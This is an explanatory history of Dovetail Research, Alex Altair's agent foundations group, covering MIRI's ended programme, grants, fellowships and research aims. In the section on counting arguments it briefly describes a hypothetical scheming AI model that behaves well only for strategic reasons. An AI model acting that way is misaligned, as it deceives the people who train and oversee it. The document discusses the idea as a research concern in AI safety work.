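# Dovetail Research: the founding and history of Alex Altair's agent foundations group

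## What gap was Dovetail meant to fill?

Dovetail Research is a small, remote research group that does mathematical work on what agents are and how they work inside, in the hope of making AI safer. An agent, in this sense, is roughly a system that has a goal, models the world around it and picks actions that serve the goal. Alex Altair, until then an independent researcher, put the group together in 2024 and 2025, and he now leads it with Alfred Harwood, a physicist by training. Their field goes by the name of agent foundations: mathematical and conceptual research on what agents, goals, optimization and world models are, with the purpose of making the behaviour of advanced AI predictable. (A world model is information inside an agent from which one could recover the workings of its environment.)

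### MIRI's programme and its end

The name "agent foundations" comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded in 2000. They first aimed to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring better morals. Yudkowsky gave up that assumption, and around 2003 the institute turned to making such AI safe. Agent foundations became its main research focus in 2013, according to MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*.

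The original agenda covered problems that standard theories of rational choice mostly leave out: how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical claims it hasn't had time to prove or refute, how it can learn about a world that contains it, and what grounds it could have for trusting a successor smarter than itself. It also included decision theory. MIRI's researchers later regrouped most of the agenda as "embedded agency", the study of agents that are part of the world they act on. They wanted to understand how reasoning, planning and self-modelling fit together before anyone built a powerful system out of them.

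Altair describes the aim more broadly in *My research agenda in agent foundations*, a post that others were citing by November 2023. Agent foundations researchers want, but don't have, something for agents like Newton's *Principia*, which let people answer questions about moving bodies, or the Church–Turing thesis, which let them see what computers could and could not do. They often call their field pre-paradigmatic, a word that goes back to Thomas Kuhn's account of how sciences develop. It means that they roughly agree on which phenomena need explaining but have no shared set of concepts, theories or methods. Altair explains on the *Pre-paradigmatic* page of Dovetail's wiki that this is why so many of the group's problems are about finding definitions.

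Nearly everyone in the field considers optimization central, for example. Dovetail's *Optimization* provisionally describes it as steering the future into a smaller region of the space of possible states. A bottle cap fits that description because it keeps in the bottle water that could otherwise end up anywhere, yet hardly anyone would call a bottle cap an optimizer. A ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley poses the same problem. In Dovetail's *Defining optimization*, Altair accepts the odd conclusion that cases like the ball count as optimization, but lists the bottle cap among the difficulties that a good definition would have to resolve.

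MIRI's retreat from this work was gradual. From 2017 to 2020 it mainly pursued more engineering-heavy research, which Nate Soares, one of its leaders, judged in December 2020 to have "largely failed". The Agent Foundations team stayed the same size, and MIRI did not try to enlarge it in 2021 and 2022. On 4 January 2024 the new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy and communications would probably rank above research from then on. But he promised to continue the research programmes, and MIRI repeated both points in its *April 2024 Newsletter*.

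The promise lapsed two months later, when MIRI announced in its June 2024 newsletter that Scott Garrabrant and the rest of the Agent Foundations team would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up and sponsored the team, had become pessimistic about "this type of work yielding significant results within the relevant timeframes". MIRI's leaders had considered giving the team a different focus, or keeping it as an independent group under MIRI's legal umbrella with its own restricted funding, and decided against both. Abram Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that MIRI had "eliminated" the team and that he had been out of a job for more than a month. A reader of the newsletter on the forum LessWrong found the decision odd for an institute that wanted to halt AI development, since this research looked like an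 obvious use of the extra time a halt was meant to provide.

By the end of the year, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), an outside survey of research agendas, had listed "MIRI Agent Foundations" as inactive, with a note that some of the team were still working on alignment elsewhere. Its editorial includes the line "MIRI is a policy org now."

### Was Dovetail a replacement?

The same survey listed Altair's small group among the live agendas, which could suggest a handover from MIRI. Altair had been a MIRI fellow, according to Dovetail's *Contributors*. He advertised for a paid collaborator in *Work with me on agent foundations* (2024) on 21 September, less than three months after the MIRI team left.

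The earlier dates don't fit, though. Altair began independent research in agent foundations at the beginning of 2022, when MIRI still had its team. He led a volunteer project on the subject at AI Safety Camp in the first quarter of 2024, after MIRI had made policy its priority but before it announced that the researchers would leave. He gives a different reason in *Report and retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* (2025). Over time it had come to seem sensible to mentor other people and recruit them for parts of his own agenda, and the camp had been an experiment.

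Altair's agenda also differed from MIRI's. In the 2023 post he left out decision theory and game theory, which he counted among the field's core topics, partly because MIRI had already covered them comparatively well and partly because they had never much interested him. The timing is therefore only weak evidence that he founded Dovetail to replace MIRI's team. MIRI's exit did leave the field without the institution that had started it, which makes a small group more important than it would otherwise be. But Altair himself describes a gap in the arguments.

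### Altair's case for formal theory

Altair is convinced that powerful AI threatens human survival. In Dovetail's *Our research agenda*, he argues that everyone who shares this belief holds it on conceptual grounds. Nobody has observed a superhuman AI causing harm, as doctors have observed malaria killing people, and nobody can calculate the danger from a physical model, as one might for a volcano. He thinks the conceptual arguments are right, but they give little precise guidance beyond not building such AI, and many machine-learning engineers remain unpersuaded. He expects that theorems would help developers build AI safely, make it easier for rival parties to coordinate, and give regulation a firmer basis.

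Counting arguments are a good example of what Altair wants to fix. A researcher who worries that training will produce a scheming model, one that behaves well only for strategic reasons, may argue that there are many more possible scheming models than honest ones. Informal versions of this argument leave open which set of models is being counted and by what measure. In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024), Altair considers this style of argument a good one and says that someone eventually has to do the counting formally.

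His camp team worked on the problem in that title, which is whether a system that behaves like an agent must also have the structure of an agent inside. The distinction is familiar from programming. Dovetail's *Behavior versus structure* gives the examples of *x* + *x* and 2*x*, which always produce the same answer, and of quicksort and bubblesort, which return the same sorted list by quite different methods. Structure matters more for safety, because good behaviour on tested inputs doesn't guarantee good behaviour on the rest, whereas the internal mechanism determines what the system will do on all of them.

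Suppose a delivery robot sees the way ahead at each step as either clear or blocked. One version has a map, works out where each route would lead and takes the one that ends at the right door. Another has only a lookup table, which lists the next move for every possible history of "clear" and "blocked", copied from what the planning robot would have done. The two behave identically, but the table contains no map, search or goal. The naive answer to the agent structure problem is therefore no, because a system can behave like an agent without being structured like one.

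But the table needs about a million rows for histories 20 steps long, and more than a thousand trillion for histories of 50 steps. Altair proposes considering only systems with a reasonably short description, which rules out such tables. The limit can't be too strict, since a ten-line program won't do well at much. The test environments also have to be varied. If they were all mazes without loops, the rule "stay against the left wall" would solve every one, and that rule isn't very agent-like.

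With those repairs, the theorem he is after looks roughly like this. Call anything that takes in observations and puts out actions a policy. Run it for *t* steps in every environment of some diverse class, write *ε* for the amount by which its performance falls short of the ideal, and write *ℓ* for the length of its description. Then find a function *f* such that, for every policy,

degree of agent structure ≥ *f*(*t*, *ε*, *ℓ*),

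where *f* rises as the run gets longer, the shortfall smaller and the description shorter. "Agent structure" here means, tentatively, a world model that updates on observations, a planning module that uses the model to predict what candidate actions would do, and some representation of values that selects among the predicted outcomes. A lookup table would score zero and an ideal agent the maximum.

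This is so far only a hope. The inequality holds trivially if *f* is zero everywhere, and whether a more informative *f* exists depends on definitions that Altair had not yet supplied. He acknowledges this and declines to call the statement even a conjecture. The set-up also keeps the policy separate from its environment, which makes the mathematics easier but leaves out the embedded agents that MIRI's team had cared about.

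The question does have a connection to MIRI. Altair recounts in Dovetail's *Agent structure problem* that Garrabrant wrote a short post about it in 2019, and that the question became popular when John Wentworth, another researcher in the field, described his own version and offered a bounty for progress. It belongs to a family that Wentworth calls selection theorems. In *Selection Theorems*, he explains that these are results about what kinds of agent a process such as natural selection or machine-learning training will favour across a broad class of environments.

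Altair would be happy whether or not good performance implies agent structure. If it does, a developer could bound how agentic a model is from its training score alone. If it doesn't, some systems perform reliably across many environments without being agents. Those systems would be less dangerous, and a society that knew how to build them would feel less economic pressure to build agents.

### The research bets

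The wiki presents this problem as part of a larger agenda, which Altair describes as a set of bets. He wrote all of the wiki's initial content, using "we" throughout, and warns in *About this wiki* that readers should take its statements about agents as the group's opinion.

One bet is that many aspects of the case for existential risk can become theorems. Dovetail's *How theory can help AI safety* gives the example of an AI that is approximately a utility maximizer, meaning that it chooses whatever scores highest on some numerical measure of value, when that measure differs a little from what humanity values. Many people's beliefs about AI risk depend on how good or bad the long-run future is likely to be in that case, and nobody has a theorem that answers this. The proofs are meant to help people understand how such systems behave, not to build "provably safe" AI or verify particular software.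 This seems the safer of the bets, since a clear theorem would improve the debate even if no engineer ever used it. The debate would probably then shift to whether real systems satisfy the theorem's assumptions.

Dovetail's bet on finding safe architectures is more ambitious, and it depends on three assumptions that must all hold. The first is that a system's safety depends largely on general properties of its architecture, such as how strongly it optimizes, whether its optimization stays within a limited domain, and how close it comes to an ideal agent. The second is that mathematics is a more efficient way to understand those properties than experiments on existing models. The third is that people can apply the conclusions to the AI systems they build.

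The part about application is the least developed so far. Altair mostly expects qualitative results, like those of complexity theory, rather than numbers that an engineer can plug in, such as those Newton's mechanics supplied for ballistics. A programmer who learns that no fast algorithm solves a problem exactly will settle for an approximate one, and doesn't need to work out the running time in seconds first. Altair also hopes for some results that point engineers towards or away from a whole class of designs, in the way that chaos theory gives forecasters a strong reason not to try to predict the weather a month ahead.

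For AI, such a result might be that a certain training method has a nonzero probability of producing corrigible agents, meaning agents that accept correction from people. With much more work, researchers could then raise that figure to a useful level and turn the result into advice about training code.

### Too slow, or too far from real systems?

Soares and Yudkowsky, who started the field, withdrew their sponsorship because they no longer expected results in time. Altair was not much more optimistic in 2023, when he expected even incremental results to take years. He also thought that one more person would do more good by slowing AI down than by joining him, but that he should do theory anyway because it was what he was best at.

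A commenter on that post asked how anyone would know whether the research was making real progress. Another reader answered that pressure for quick feedback pushes people towards problems that are easy to check, and that Einstein spent about ten years with a puzzle about light before he had a theory. Altair answered that the arguments for AI risk are older than useful neural networks, so the danger can't come from anything peculiar to current systems. He was looking for the formal version of those arguments, and occasionally checked that his ideas could still apply to machine learning in principle.

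Two years later, Altair (2025) addressed the complaint about distance from real systems in *Agent foundations*. He wrote that it was hard even to think of how experiments would be relevant to his work, because powerful agents don't exist yet and existing models don't display what he is trying to understand. In his view, researchers already know the underlying laws but don't understand what follows from them. He compared this to computability theory, which Alan Turing worked out in 1936 without needing experiments.

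One commenter disagreed with nearly all of it in a very long comment. The commenter argued that humans are partly agents, and so are current models, which anyone can query cheaply. If a theory of agency can't tell us anything about either, the commenter saw no reason to trust it about the first dangerous system. The commenter added that most elegant mathematics never applies to anything, and that computation may have been unusually easy to formalize. A defender of the field listed ideas that began with theory, including Turing machines and Leo Szilard's resolution of the Maxwell's demon paradox, and pointed out that most experiments lead nowhere too. The critic replied that such ideas lasted because scientists later tested them with experiments.

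The critic seems to be right about testing. A theorem that ties performance to internal structure should hold for small trained networks as well as superhuman ones, and researchers can look inside the small ones to check. Altair's remark about existing models dates from August 2025, and it gets harder to defend the more deployed models plan and act on their own. Turing's example is still relevant because it shows that a theory can come well before the machines it describes, though it can't show that agents will turn out to be as tidy as computation.

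In the 2023 post, Altair gave himself a rough timetable based on the length of a doctorate. He expected to have the material for a coherent paper by the end of his third year (2024, counting from the beginning of 2022), and hoped to have a substantial body of results, including negative ones, by the end of his sixth (2027).

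## How did one researcher's project become a group?

Altair began recruiting without the backing of an institution. He had dropped out of college twice, had worked at several companies but never in academia, and was teaching himself the graduate mathematics curriculum. He had been around people who worry about AI and human survival since about 2010. Besides his fellowship at MIRI, Dovetail's biography of him lists time as a scholar at MATS, a programme that pairs aspiring alignment researchers with experienced mentors. He started with volunteers, then used a small grant to hire people, and announced the group's name only after that.

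### The camp project

At AI Safety Camp, a research lead runs a part-time project with a team of volunteers for about three months. Nicky Pochinkov's *AISC 2024* (2023) summarizes the projects offered for early 2024. Altair's project, "Does sufficient optimization imply agent structure?", was one of four on agent foundations. Many of the other leads wanted programmers, but Altair wanted people who could look for the right definitions of words like "agent" and "plan", and who knew how proofs work and how formalisms relate to reality.

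Altair asked for one to three people and ended up with six: Einar Urdshals, Tyler Tracy, Jasmina Nasufi, Mateusz Bagiński, Amaury Lorin and Alfred Harwood. They worked a few hours a week, which Altair explains in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* was too little time to find and prove a theorem. Instead, they looked for existing literature and worked on preliminary questions: what "structure" and "modular" could mean mathematically, when one thing counts as a model of another, how planning relates to search, and what a heuristic is.

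Altair's closing talk at the camp, published as *Talk transcript: What "structure" is and why it matters*, shows more clearly how far they had got. He told the other participants that an ideal agent is an algorithm that anyone can write down but no real machine could run, because it weighs every possible action in every possible world. He thought that many systems close to this algorithm would perform almost as well. The agent structure problem is whether the converse is true, that systems that perform almost as well are close to the algorithm.

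The team lacked a measure of distance between algorithms, which they needed to define "close". By the end they were learning algorithmic information theory, which measures an object's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Altair suspected that its techniques would let someone state how many bits a given system is from an ideal agent. He published the team's formal set-up on 30 April 2024 and noted that other posts on their progress might follow.

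Harwood's involvement was probably the camp's more important result for the group's history. He had written a physics doctorate at University College London on feedback loops in quantum mechanics, and he became interested in agent foundations through the camp. Altair later mentioned that one member of the camp team had continued working with him part-time. He didn't name the person, but it was probably Harwood, the only member of the team who was also in the first group of fellows.

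### A grant of $60,000

Altair received $60,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which made small grants to individuals and groups working on AI risk and other threats to the long-run future.

It is unclear when the fund awarded Altair the $60,000 grant. One grants database dates it to January 2024, but in September of that year Altair wrote that he had "recently received" it. The fund's own report, *Long Term Future Fund March 2024 Payout Recommendations* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024), lists recipients, amounts and months for awards from May 2023 to April 2024. Altair isn't named in it, and none of the anonymous awards is for $60,000. He could be one of thirteen grantees who asked the fund to publish nothing about them, but he advertised the grant himself and had no obvious reason to hide it. The fund more likely made the award after April. January may be when he applied, since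 he waited long enough for the money that he paid one researcher himself in the meantime.

The grant was fairly large by the fund's standards. Zhang and colleagues report that the fund paid out 141 grants over eleven months, worth about $5.4 million in total, or about $38,000 each on average. Much of that money went to stipends for individuals to study or do research for a few months. John Wentworth, whose version of the agent structure problem the camp team had taken up, received a larger grant in agent foundations, $200,000 for a year of his own research. The offer allowed Altair to take his whole grant as salary, but he decided to spend most of it on other people.

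Dovetail can't return to the Long-Term Future Fund for more funding. A new Transformative AI Fund has replaced it, according to EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed*.

### The fellowship

*Work with me on agent foundations*, Altair's September 2024 advertisement, didn't mention Dovetail. Altair introduced himself as an independent researcher with a grant "to fund someone to do research with me", and called the position an independent fellowship. He thought it could resemble an internship or a postdoc, depending on who applied, and that the fellow might even end up advising him. He put his own mathematics at the level of a second-year graduate student and warned applicants that they might know more than he did.

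Altair offered fellows $25 an hour for 20 hours a week over three months, with a decent chance of an extension, and everything was negotiable. He estimated that the rate was about what a graduate student earns. He chose 20 hours partly to make the grant last and partly because he thinks that beyond that point, people get less out of each extra hour on a big abstract problem. A full 13-week term would cost him about $6,500 per fellow. The work was remote, with two to five meetings a week, and each fellow had to produce a write-up at the end, with or without results.

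Applicants filled in a form, had a 20-minute conversation with Altair, and then had an hour-long interview about their research interests and possible projects. Next they wrote a proposal, which Altair expected to take four to eight hours and paid $200 for, and spent a final hour going through it with him. The process was long for a three-month, part-time job, but Altair was treating the fellowship as an extended trial for working together longer, and a proposal shows fairly directly whether someone can turn a vague question into a project.

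Fourteen people applied. Altair interviewed four and accepted three, according to his *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship*. The applicants fell into two clusters, those who already belonged to the agent foundations and LessWrong community and those who seemed to be applying to anything connected with AI. He suspected that the second group had found the advertisement in the larger Slack workspaces where he had posted it. He turned down others because their interests were too far from his, their mathematics was too weak, or they were so advanced that he would be no help to them. He was still impressed by the applicants and wished he had more money to give out.

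The member of the camp team who had stayed on joined automatically, which made four. *Come join Dovetail's agent foundations fellowship talks & discussion*, an invitation to an online event, lists them with their topics:

- Alfred Harwood, on whether agent-like behaviour generalizes.
- José Pedro Faustino, an undergraduate in mathematics and computer science at the University of São Paulo, on the agent structure problem and the internal model principle, a result from control theory.
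- Dalcy Ku, an undergraduate at Harvard, on selection theorems.
- Daniel C, a master's student in applied mathematics at Imperial College London, on the building blocks of ontologies, roughly the sets of concepts in which an agent describes its world.

Altair was to speak on what a world model is. Of the five people in the group, only Harwood had a doctorate. Altair, in his mid-thirties, was noticeably older than everyone he had worked with.

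### When did it become Dovetail?

At the end of 2024, the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* still listed the work under Altair's own name, as "Altair agent foundations". Altair corrected the entry in a comment, writing that he was "currently calling it 'Dovetail research'". The name was "not publicly written anywhere yet", but he thought listing it might help people who searched for it later in the year. He also asked the reviewers to add Faustino, and estimated that the staff had averaged two full-time people over 2024.

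The name Dovetail was first used in public in the comment, most likely in January 2025, three or four months after Altair had advertised for fellows. The review reports the mathematics scores of OpenAI's o3 model, which OpenAI announced on 20 December 2024, so it can't have come out before the last days of that year, and "later this year" would be an odd thing to write with only a few days left. The invitation to the talks has Dovetail in its title, so it must be later than the comment. It is earlier than the retrospective, which includes the cost of the talks in past spending.

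Altair explains in the retrospective why he wanted a name, but not why he chose "Dovetail". He had far more problems in mind than he could work on, and he wanted a say in which of them the money went to. But he didn't think it made sense for him to be the visible focus. He wanted an agenda to define the group "rather than … a specific set of people", and an identity separate from his own would help with that.

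The main thing Altair made for this purpose was the website, which includes the wiki that sets out the agenda. He had found it very hard to write one standard explanation, partly because applicants and grant makers need detail on different parts, and he hoped that linked pages would let each reader find the right ones. He wasn't very happy with the wiki and thought it should be about twice as long. He had also written every page of it himself, which shows how far the group still was from what he wanted. Dovetail would still have had its agenda if the others had left, but it is much less clear that the agenda would have survived without him.

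### Where the money went

Legally, Dovetail was even less of a group. Altair received the grant into his personal bank account, reported it to the US tax authorities as income, and personally paid fellows for the hours they worked for Dovetail. He did not use this grant to seek tax-exempt status or take it through a fiscal sponsor, an existing organization that receives and administers money for a project without its own legal body. Zhang and colleagues mention several other LTFF-funded projects that used fiscal sponsors, and a new organization, Palisade Research, that planned to spend part of its grant on applying for tax-exempt status.

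He did publish his accounts, though, which few projects of this size do. By mid-February 2025 the spending looked like this:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Pay for four fellows, at $25 an hour | about $24,000 |
| Website | $2,600 |
| Logo and illustrations, by two designers | $800 |
| Copy-editing of posts | $240 |
| Running the talks and editing the videos | $200 |
| Total | about $27,840 |
| Left from $60,000, before tax | about $32,160 |

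The pay covered 960 hours of research, which Altair rounds to 1,000. Everything else cost $3,840, or about 14% of the total. The fellows worked fewer hours than he had planned, which left more money for an extension.

The real balance was probably lower than the last line of the table. Altair doesn't say how much tax he owed on the grant. The $24,000 also excludes what he had paid the first researcher before the money arrived, which he regarded as retroactively part of the grant. That researcher was almost certainly Harwood, since the others joined through the advertisement. The table has no line for Altair's own salary. He wrote that it wasn't well defined whether he had one, since the whole sum was legally his income and he was choosing to pass most of it on.

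He looked for contractors to write up two results from control theory, the internal model principle and the good regulator theorem, in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Plenty of people were interested, but he soon concluded that the work would cost far more than it was worth to him.

Altair gives two different lengths for the extension. He opens the retrospective by announcing another four months, but in a footnote he plans to continue for another three, which "should put us at about $60k of spending". If the first $24,000 covered the three months that he gives as the length of the fellowship, the fellows cost about $8,000 a month. Four more months would cost $32,000, almost exactly what was left, while three would leave about $8,000 unspent. Four months fits the table better, though three could be right if he was counting tax or his earlier payments. He may also have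 written the footnote when one month of the extension had already passed. Either way, the grant would run out around the middle of 2025.

### What Altair learned about leading

In the advertisement, Altair had estimated that the camp team needed about six weeks to get up to speed on the agent structure problem, and he hoped to find someone who was further along. After the fellowship, he judged that both groups had spent most of their three months learning the background. The first $24,000 had therefore gone mostly to training, and he would benefit from it only if the same people stayed, which is why he was so keen on the extension.

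He also regretted how he had divided up the work. He cares about working with people only on terms that they want too, so he had let each fellow take the project that interested them most, and the four fellows ended up on four different projects. They collaborated less than they might have, and he couldn't keep up with the technical side of all four projects, even those he had suggested. Looking back, he thought that some fellows would have been just as happy with another topic, and that he could have had some of them share a project. This seems right, and it matters more for Dovetail than for most groups, because a group held together by a shared agenda needs one narrow enough that its members can follow each other's work.

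The weekly meetings didn't make up for this because they were mostly check-ins. Altair wished he had asked everyone to present their project to the others a few weeks in. Some things worked without much planning. He had set up a small Discord server and invited a few outside researchers, and the fellows used it so much that he stopped following every conversation. They also began arranging their own calls to read papers and textbooks together.

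Altair came away thinking he was a reasonably good fit for leading researchers, and leaned slightly further towards leading instead of doing the research himself. He had funding, almost entirely positive anonymous feedback, and people who chose to spend a lot of their time in his groups. He was cautious about this evidence because he had repeatedly seen others get funding and followers when, in his opinion, they were clearly not a good use of either. He had hardly any research results of his own yet, so they couldn't help settle the question.

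His next aim was to make Dovetail "an actual org". He mainly meant having enough money to employ people full-time for at least a year, since three-month terms were spent mostly on training. The grant was too small for that. Even at $25 an hour, one person working 40 hours a week for 50 weeks would cost $50,000, and he had about $32,000 left for four people. He opened a page on the donation site Patreon, but asked anyone whose income came from AI safety not to give, because taxes and fees would take a cut of money that was already in the field. He also planned to apply for more grants. If none came through before this one ran out, he would have to decide again whether to keep paying researchers himself, which he wrote would depend partly on how AI and geopolitics were going.

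## How did the ARIA grant change Dovetail, and where does it stand in 2026?

Dovetail received a second and probably much larger grant from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the UK government set up to fund ambitious, high-risk research, so Altair didn't have to decide whether to keep paying researchers himself. Dovetail used the grant to hire a larger group of fellows. By then, Alfred Harwood was leading Dovetail with Altair.

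### The grant

ARIA spends most of its research money on large programmes, but it also makes smaller awards, called opportunity seeds, to projects outside them. In January 2025 it invited proposals for seeds in its Mathematics for Safe AI area. David "davidad" Dalrymple, who directs the area, asks how mathematics could ensure that powerful AI systems act safely and as intended in the real world. *Opportunity Seeds* (2025) set awards at £10,000 to £500,000 for up to two years. By default, recipients had to publish their work openly and release any software under permissive licences. Dovetail already posted its work on LessWrong, so this required little change.

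Dovetail fitted the call well. ARIA included formal theories of how AI systems train and what they represent internally among its examples of projects it would be excited to fund. It welcomed individuals without an institution and people with unusual backgrounds, asked for a proposal of no more than three pages, and preferred projects that other funders were unlikely to support.

ARIA had expected to fund about ten proposals but funded 15. ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* lists Dovetail Research among them, under Harwood's name. Many of the others are about verifying software or hardware. The most similar to Dovetail's are probably Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda and a project by Martin Biehl and colleagues, which tries to combine the description of a system as a physical object with its description as something with beliefs and goals.

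ARIA doesn't give the size of each award there, but it publishes all its grants and contracts above £25,000, leaving out the names of individuals. It signed three awards in this area from April to June 2025 and another ten from July to September, according to its *Procurement Pipeline* (2025) for each quarter. The 13 awards range from £87,889 to £499,977. Nine went to universities and other organizations that seem to match other projects on the list, so Dovetail's is probably among the remaining four. Three of those went to Ashgro, a fiscal sponsor for AI safety projects, and the fourth, for £299,760, went to an "Individual Creator".

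The individual's award appears to be Dovetail's because its end date fits. ARIA made it on 12 August 2025 for 12 months, and Dovetail later told applicants that its funding required them to finish by mid-August 2026. The Ashgro awards would have ended in late July 2026, November 2026 and January 2027. Dovetail's grant was therefore probably about £300,000, or roughly $400,000 at the time, nearly seven times Altair's first grant. This is only an inference, since the award could be someone else's. Francis Rhys Ward, for example, leads another of the 15 projects under his own name and could also have applied as an individual.

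Harwood may have received the money personally, as Altair had with the first grant. That would also explain why there is no sign of a UK company or charity behind Dovetail. In that case, Dovetail had several times more money but was still not legally the "actual org" Altair had wanted.

ARIA planned to choose the winners by 7 March 2025 and sign agreements within about six weeks, but all 13 of those awards date from June to September. If Dovetail's agreement does date from 12 August, the group may have gone some weeks without a grant.

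### From fellow to co-lead

When Dovetail published its list of contributors, Altair was the only leader and Harwood was still a fellow. By September 2025 they were advertising for fellows as joint leaders. ARIA names only Harwood for the project.

ARIA's rules are probably part of the reason. ARIA requires the vast majority of applicants to do most of the work in the UK, by both cost and staff time. It also usually wants a project's leader to spend at least half their time on it, ideally 80%. Altair lived in the San Francisco Bay Area and Harwood in the UK, so a proposal under Altair's name would have been harder to justify.

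Geography can't fully explain the change, since Altair could have kept the leadership and let Harwood handle the grant. Altair had always described the fellowship as a trial for working together longer, and Harwood, who went from volunteer to co-lead in under two years, is the clearest example of that succeeding. Having Harwood as co-lead also makes Dovetail less dependent on Altair.

### The new terms

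Dovetail (2025) invited applications until 15 September 2025 and planned a group of four to six people besides its two leaders. Applicants could be anyone from keen undergraduates to postdocs, but they had to be ready to do research at the level of graduate mathematics. In spring 2026, Dovetail (2026) advertised again, with higher pay and tighter limits.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
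| Pay | $25 an hour | £36,000 a year, pro rata | £62,400 a year, pro rata (£30 an hour) |
| Hours | 20 a week | Half- to full-time | Half- to full-time |
| First term | Three months | 10 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Extension | Decent chance | To a year, for some | If funding permits |
| Pay for the first term | About $6,500 | About £3,460 to £6,920 | £6,000 to £12,000 |
| Paid proposal | $200 for 4–8 hours | £200 for 6–10 hours | £200 for 6–10 hours |
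| Location | Remote | Remote, UK preferred | Remote, UK residents only |

The 2025 fellowships offered more hours and a better prospect of staying than the 2024 ones, but at a slightly lower hourly rate. At 40 hours a week, £36,000 a year comes to about £17.30 an hour, or $23 at the time. A fellow who worked full-time for a year would earn £36,000, about seven times what the 2024 terms offered for three months. If the grant was about £300,000, four to six such fellows would have cost £144,000 to £216,000, leaving the rest for Harwood, Altair and other expenses.

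The possible extension mattered more than the length of the first term, because training had taken up most of the earlier groups' three months and the new term was only ten weeks. The two leaders estimated that newcomers need about six weeks to see how the concepts relate to the research problems, which would leave about four weeks for original work if a fellow left at the end of the term. Dovetail told applicants not to expect results in that time but still asked everyone for a write-up.

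The leaders also offered sample projects for a range of abilities. An undergraduate could write an explainer for Brudno's theorem, a result about dynamical systems and complexity, or survey the differences between utility functions and the rewards used in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from a numerical score. Someone more advanced could start from a theorem by Jonathan Richens and colleagues. They proved that a policy able to achieve every goal in a certain set must contain enough information to reconstruct its environment. The project was to find a more plausible set of goals from which the same conclusion follows. The hardest project may have been to formalize the "fragility of value", the idea that an AI whose values differ only a little from humanity's could produce a future people would find almost worthless.

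### The cohort of November 2025

At least seven fellows took part in the winter cohort, which began in November 2025. Margot Stakenborg came from theoretical physics and the philosophy of physics, and Guillermo Martin from mathematics, computer science and computational neuroscience. Vardhan, who gave only one name, was studying mathematics and computer science. Léo Cymbalista was a physics undergraduate who had known about AI safety for only about a year. The other three were Santiago Cifuentes, Robert Adragna and Winter Cross.

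Several of the fellows were changing fields, so the fellowship was more a way into agent foundations than a job for people already in it. This makes Altair's old problem of training time hard to avoid, even with more money.

Altair had regretted giving his first four fellows four unrelated projects. The new projects were still mostly individual but had more in common. Cifuentes extended the theorem of Richens and colleagues, while Cross and Vardhan both studied agents with a finite memory. Stakenborg and Adragna examined the claim that different minds will form the same concepts because the world has a natural structure. Stakenborg argued against it, although one of the sample projects came from a line of research that takes the idea seriously. Martin studied when a reward function can represent someone's goals, and Cymbalista wrote an explainer of computational mechanics, a theory of how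 processes store and use information. The leaders had listed that subject as one that interested them but that they knew less about, so they may have learned from Cymbalista too.

The fellows presented their work in public talks over Zoom. Altair had held the first cohort's talks as a single event, but this time there were too many for one day, and the fellows were finishing at different times. An early version of *Upcoming Dovetail fellow talks & discussion* listed Cifuentes and Cymbalista for 31 January 2026, Cross for 7 February, Stakenborg for 12 February and Martin for 17 February. A later version added two more talks, on finite-memory agents and on the internal model principle from control theory.

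It is unclear how many of the seven stayed on. The grant probably ended around August 2026, so even a fellow who started in November 2025 could have had only about nine months, rather than a full year, unless Dovetail found other money.

### The 2026 call

In the spring Dovetail looked for fellows who could start by 1 June 2026. Ten weeks from that date is 10 August, just before the deadline set by its funding. The leaders again planned to work with roughly four to six people, but dropped the final interview about the proposal. They described world models as "a running theme" of the research, which they hadn't done in the previous call for applications.

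This time they advertised more widely among mathematicians. The Oxford Mathematical Institute (2026) published a notice on 22 April seeking applicants with strong mathematical ability "regardless of prior experience in AI safety". Advertising through mathematics departments could reach skilled people who, unlike some of Altair's first applicants, didn't already belong to the LessWrong community.

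The higher pay may have been a late change. *Research Fellowship (2026)*, an AI-written summary on an effective altruism website, lists the salary as £36,000, the same as in 2025. The program that wrote it is unlikely to have matched the previous year's figure by chance, so Dovetail probably started with the old rate and later raised it by almost three-quarters. Harwood and Altair don't explain why. They may have had trouble finding qualified people for a short job, or had leftover money that they needed to spend before August.

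They attribute the restriction to UK residents to "funding conditions". ARIA usually requires most of a project's costs and working time to fall in the UK, so the winter cohort may have used up much of what Dovetail could spend abroad. The new fellowship was less flexible than the one in 2025. Fellows had to live in the UK and finish by a fixed date, and any extension depended on money the group didn't yet have.

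This call is the most recent public news about Dovetail. There is no public list of the summer fellows, and no later announcement of a new grant, a departure or a closure. ARIA lists Dovetail's project as active, but it lists all 15 projects that way.

ARIA's spending gives a little more evidence. ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2026) for January to March lists no new awards in Mathematics for Safe AI, though Timaeus, which leads another of the 15 projects, received £186,017 from the related Safeguarded AI programme. The April to June edition lists one new award in the area, to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In June ARIA increased the contract of the software company Galois, another of the original 15, from £177,006 to almost £3.4 million.

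So ARIA was willing to give more funding to seed projects it liked, but by the end of June it had not visibly done so for Dovetail. The figures exclude small extensions, and ARIA could still make a later award. But without new money, Dovetail would again have had trained people and no way to keep paying them, as in early 2025.

### A new team in MIRI's tradition

Agent foundations research now also has a larger home. In 2026 the research organization Resolution formed an agent foundations team. Its members include Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, who were on MIRI's team until it closed, as well as Sam Eisenstat, Kaarel Hänni and Jeremy Gillen. Gillen writes in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that they will continue in the spirit of MIRI's team. Their first projects are on concepts, trust and legitimacy, and better foundations for game theory.

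Resolution plans to hire more experienced researchers first, and interns and junior researchers later. Ngo writes in *Richard Ngo's Shortform* that it was formerly called Sequent, and that it offered him a post as a staff research scientist in agent foundations but then withdrew the offer. Dovetail has lacked posts of that kind. For now the two groups fit together fairly well, because Dovetail trains newcomers to the subject for a few months, and the best of them might then move on to Resolution.

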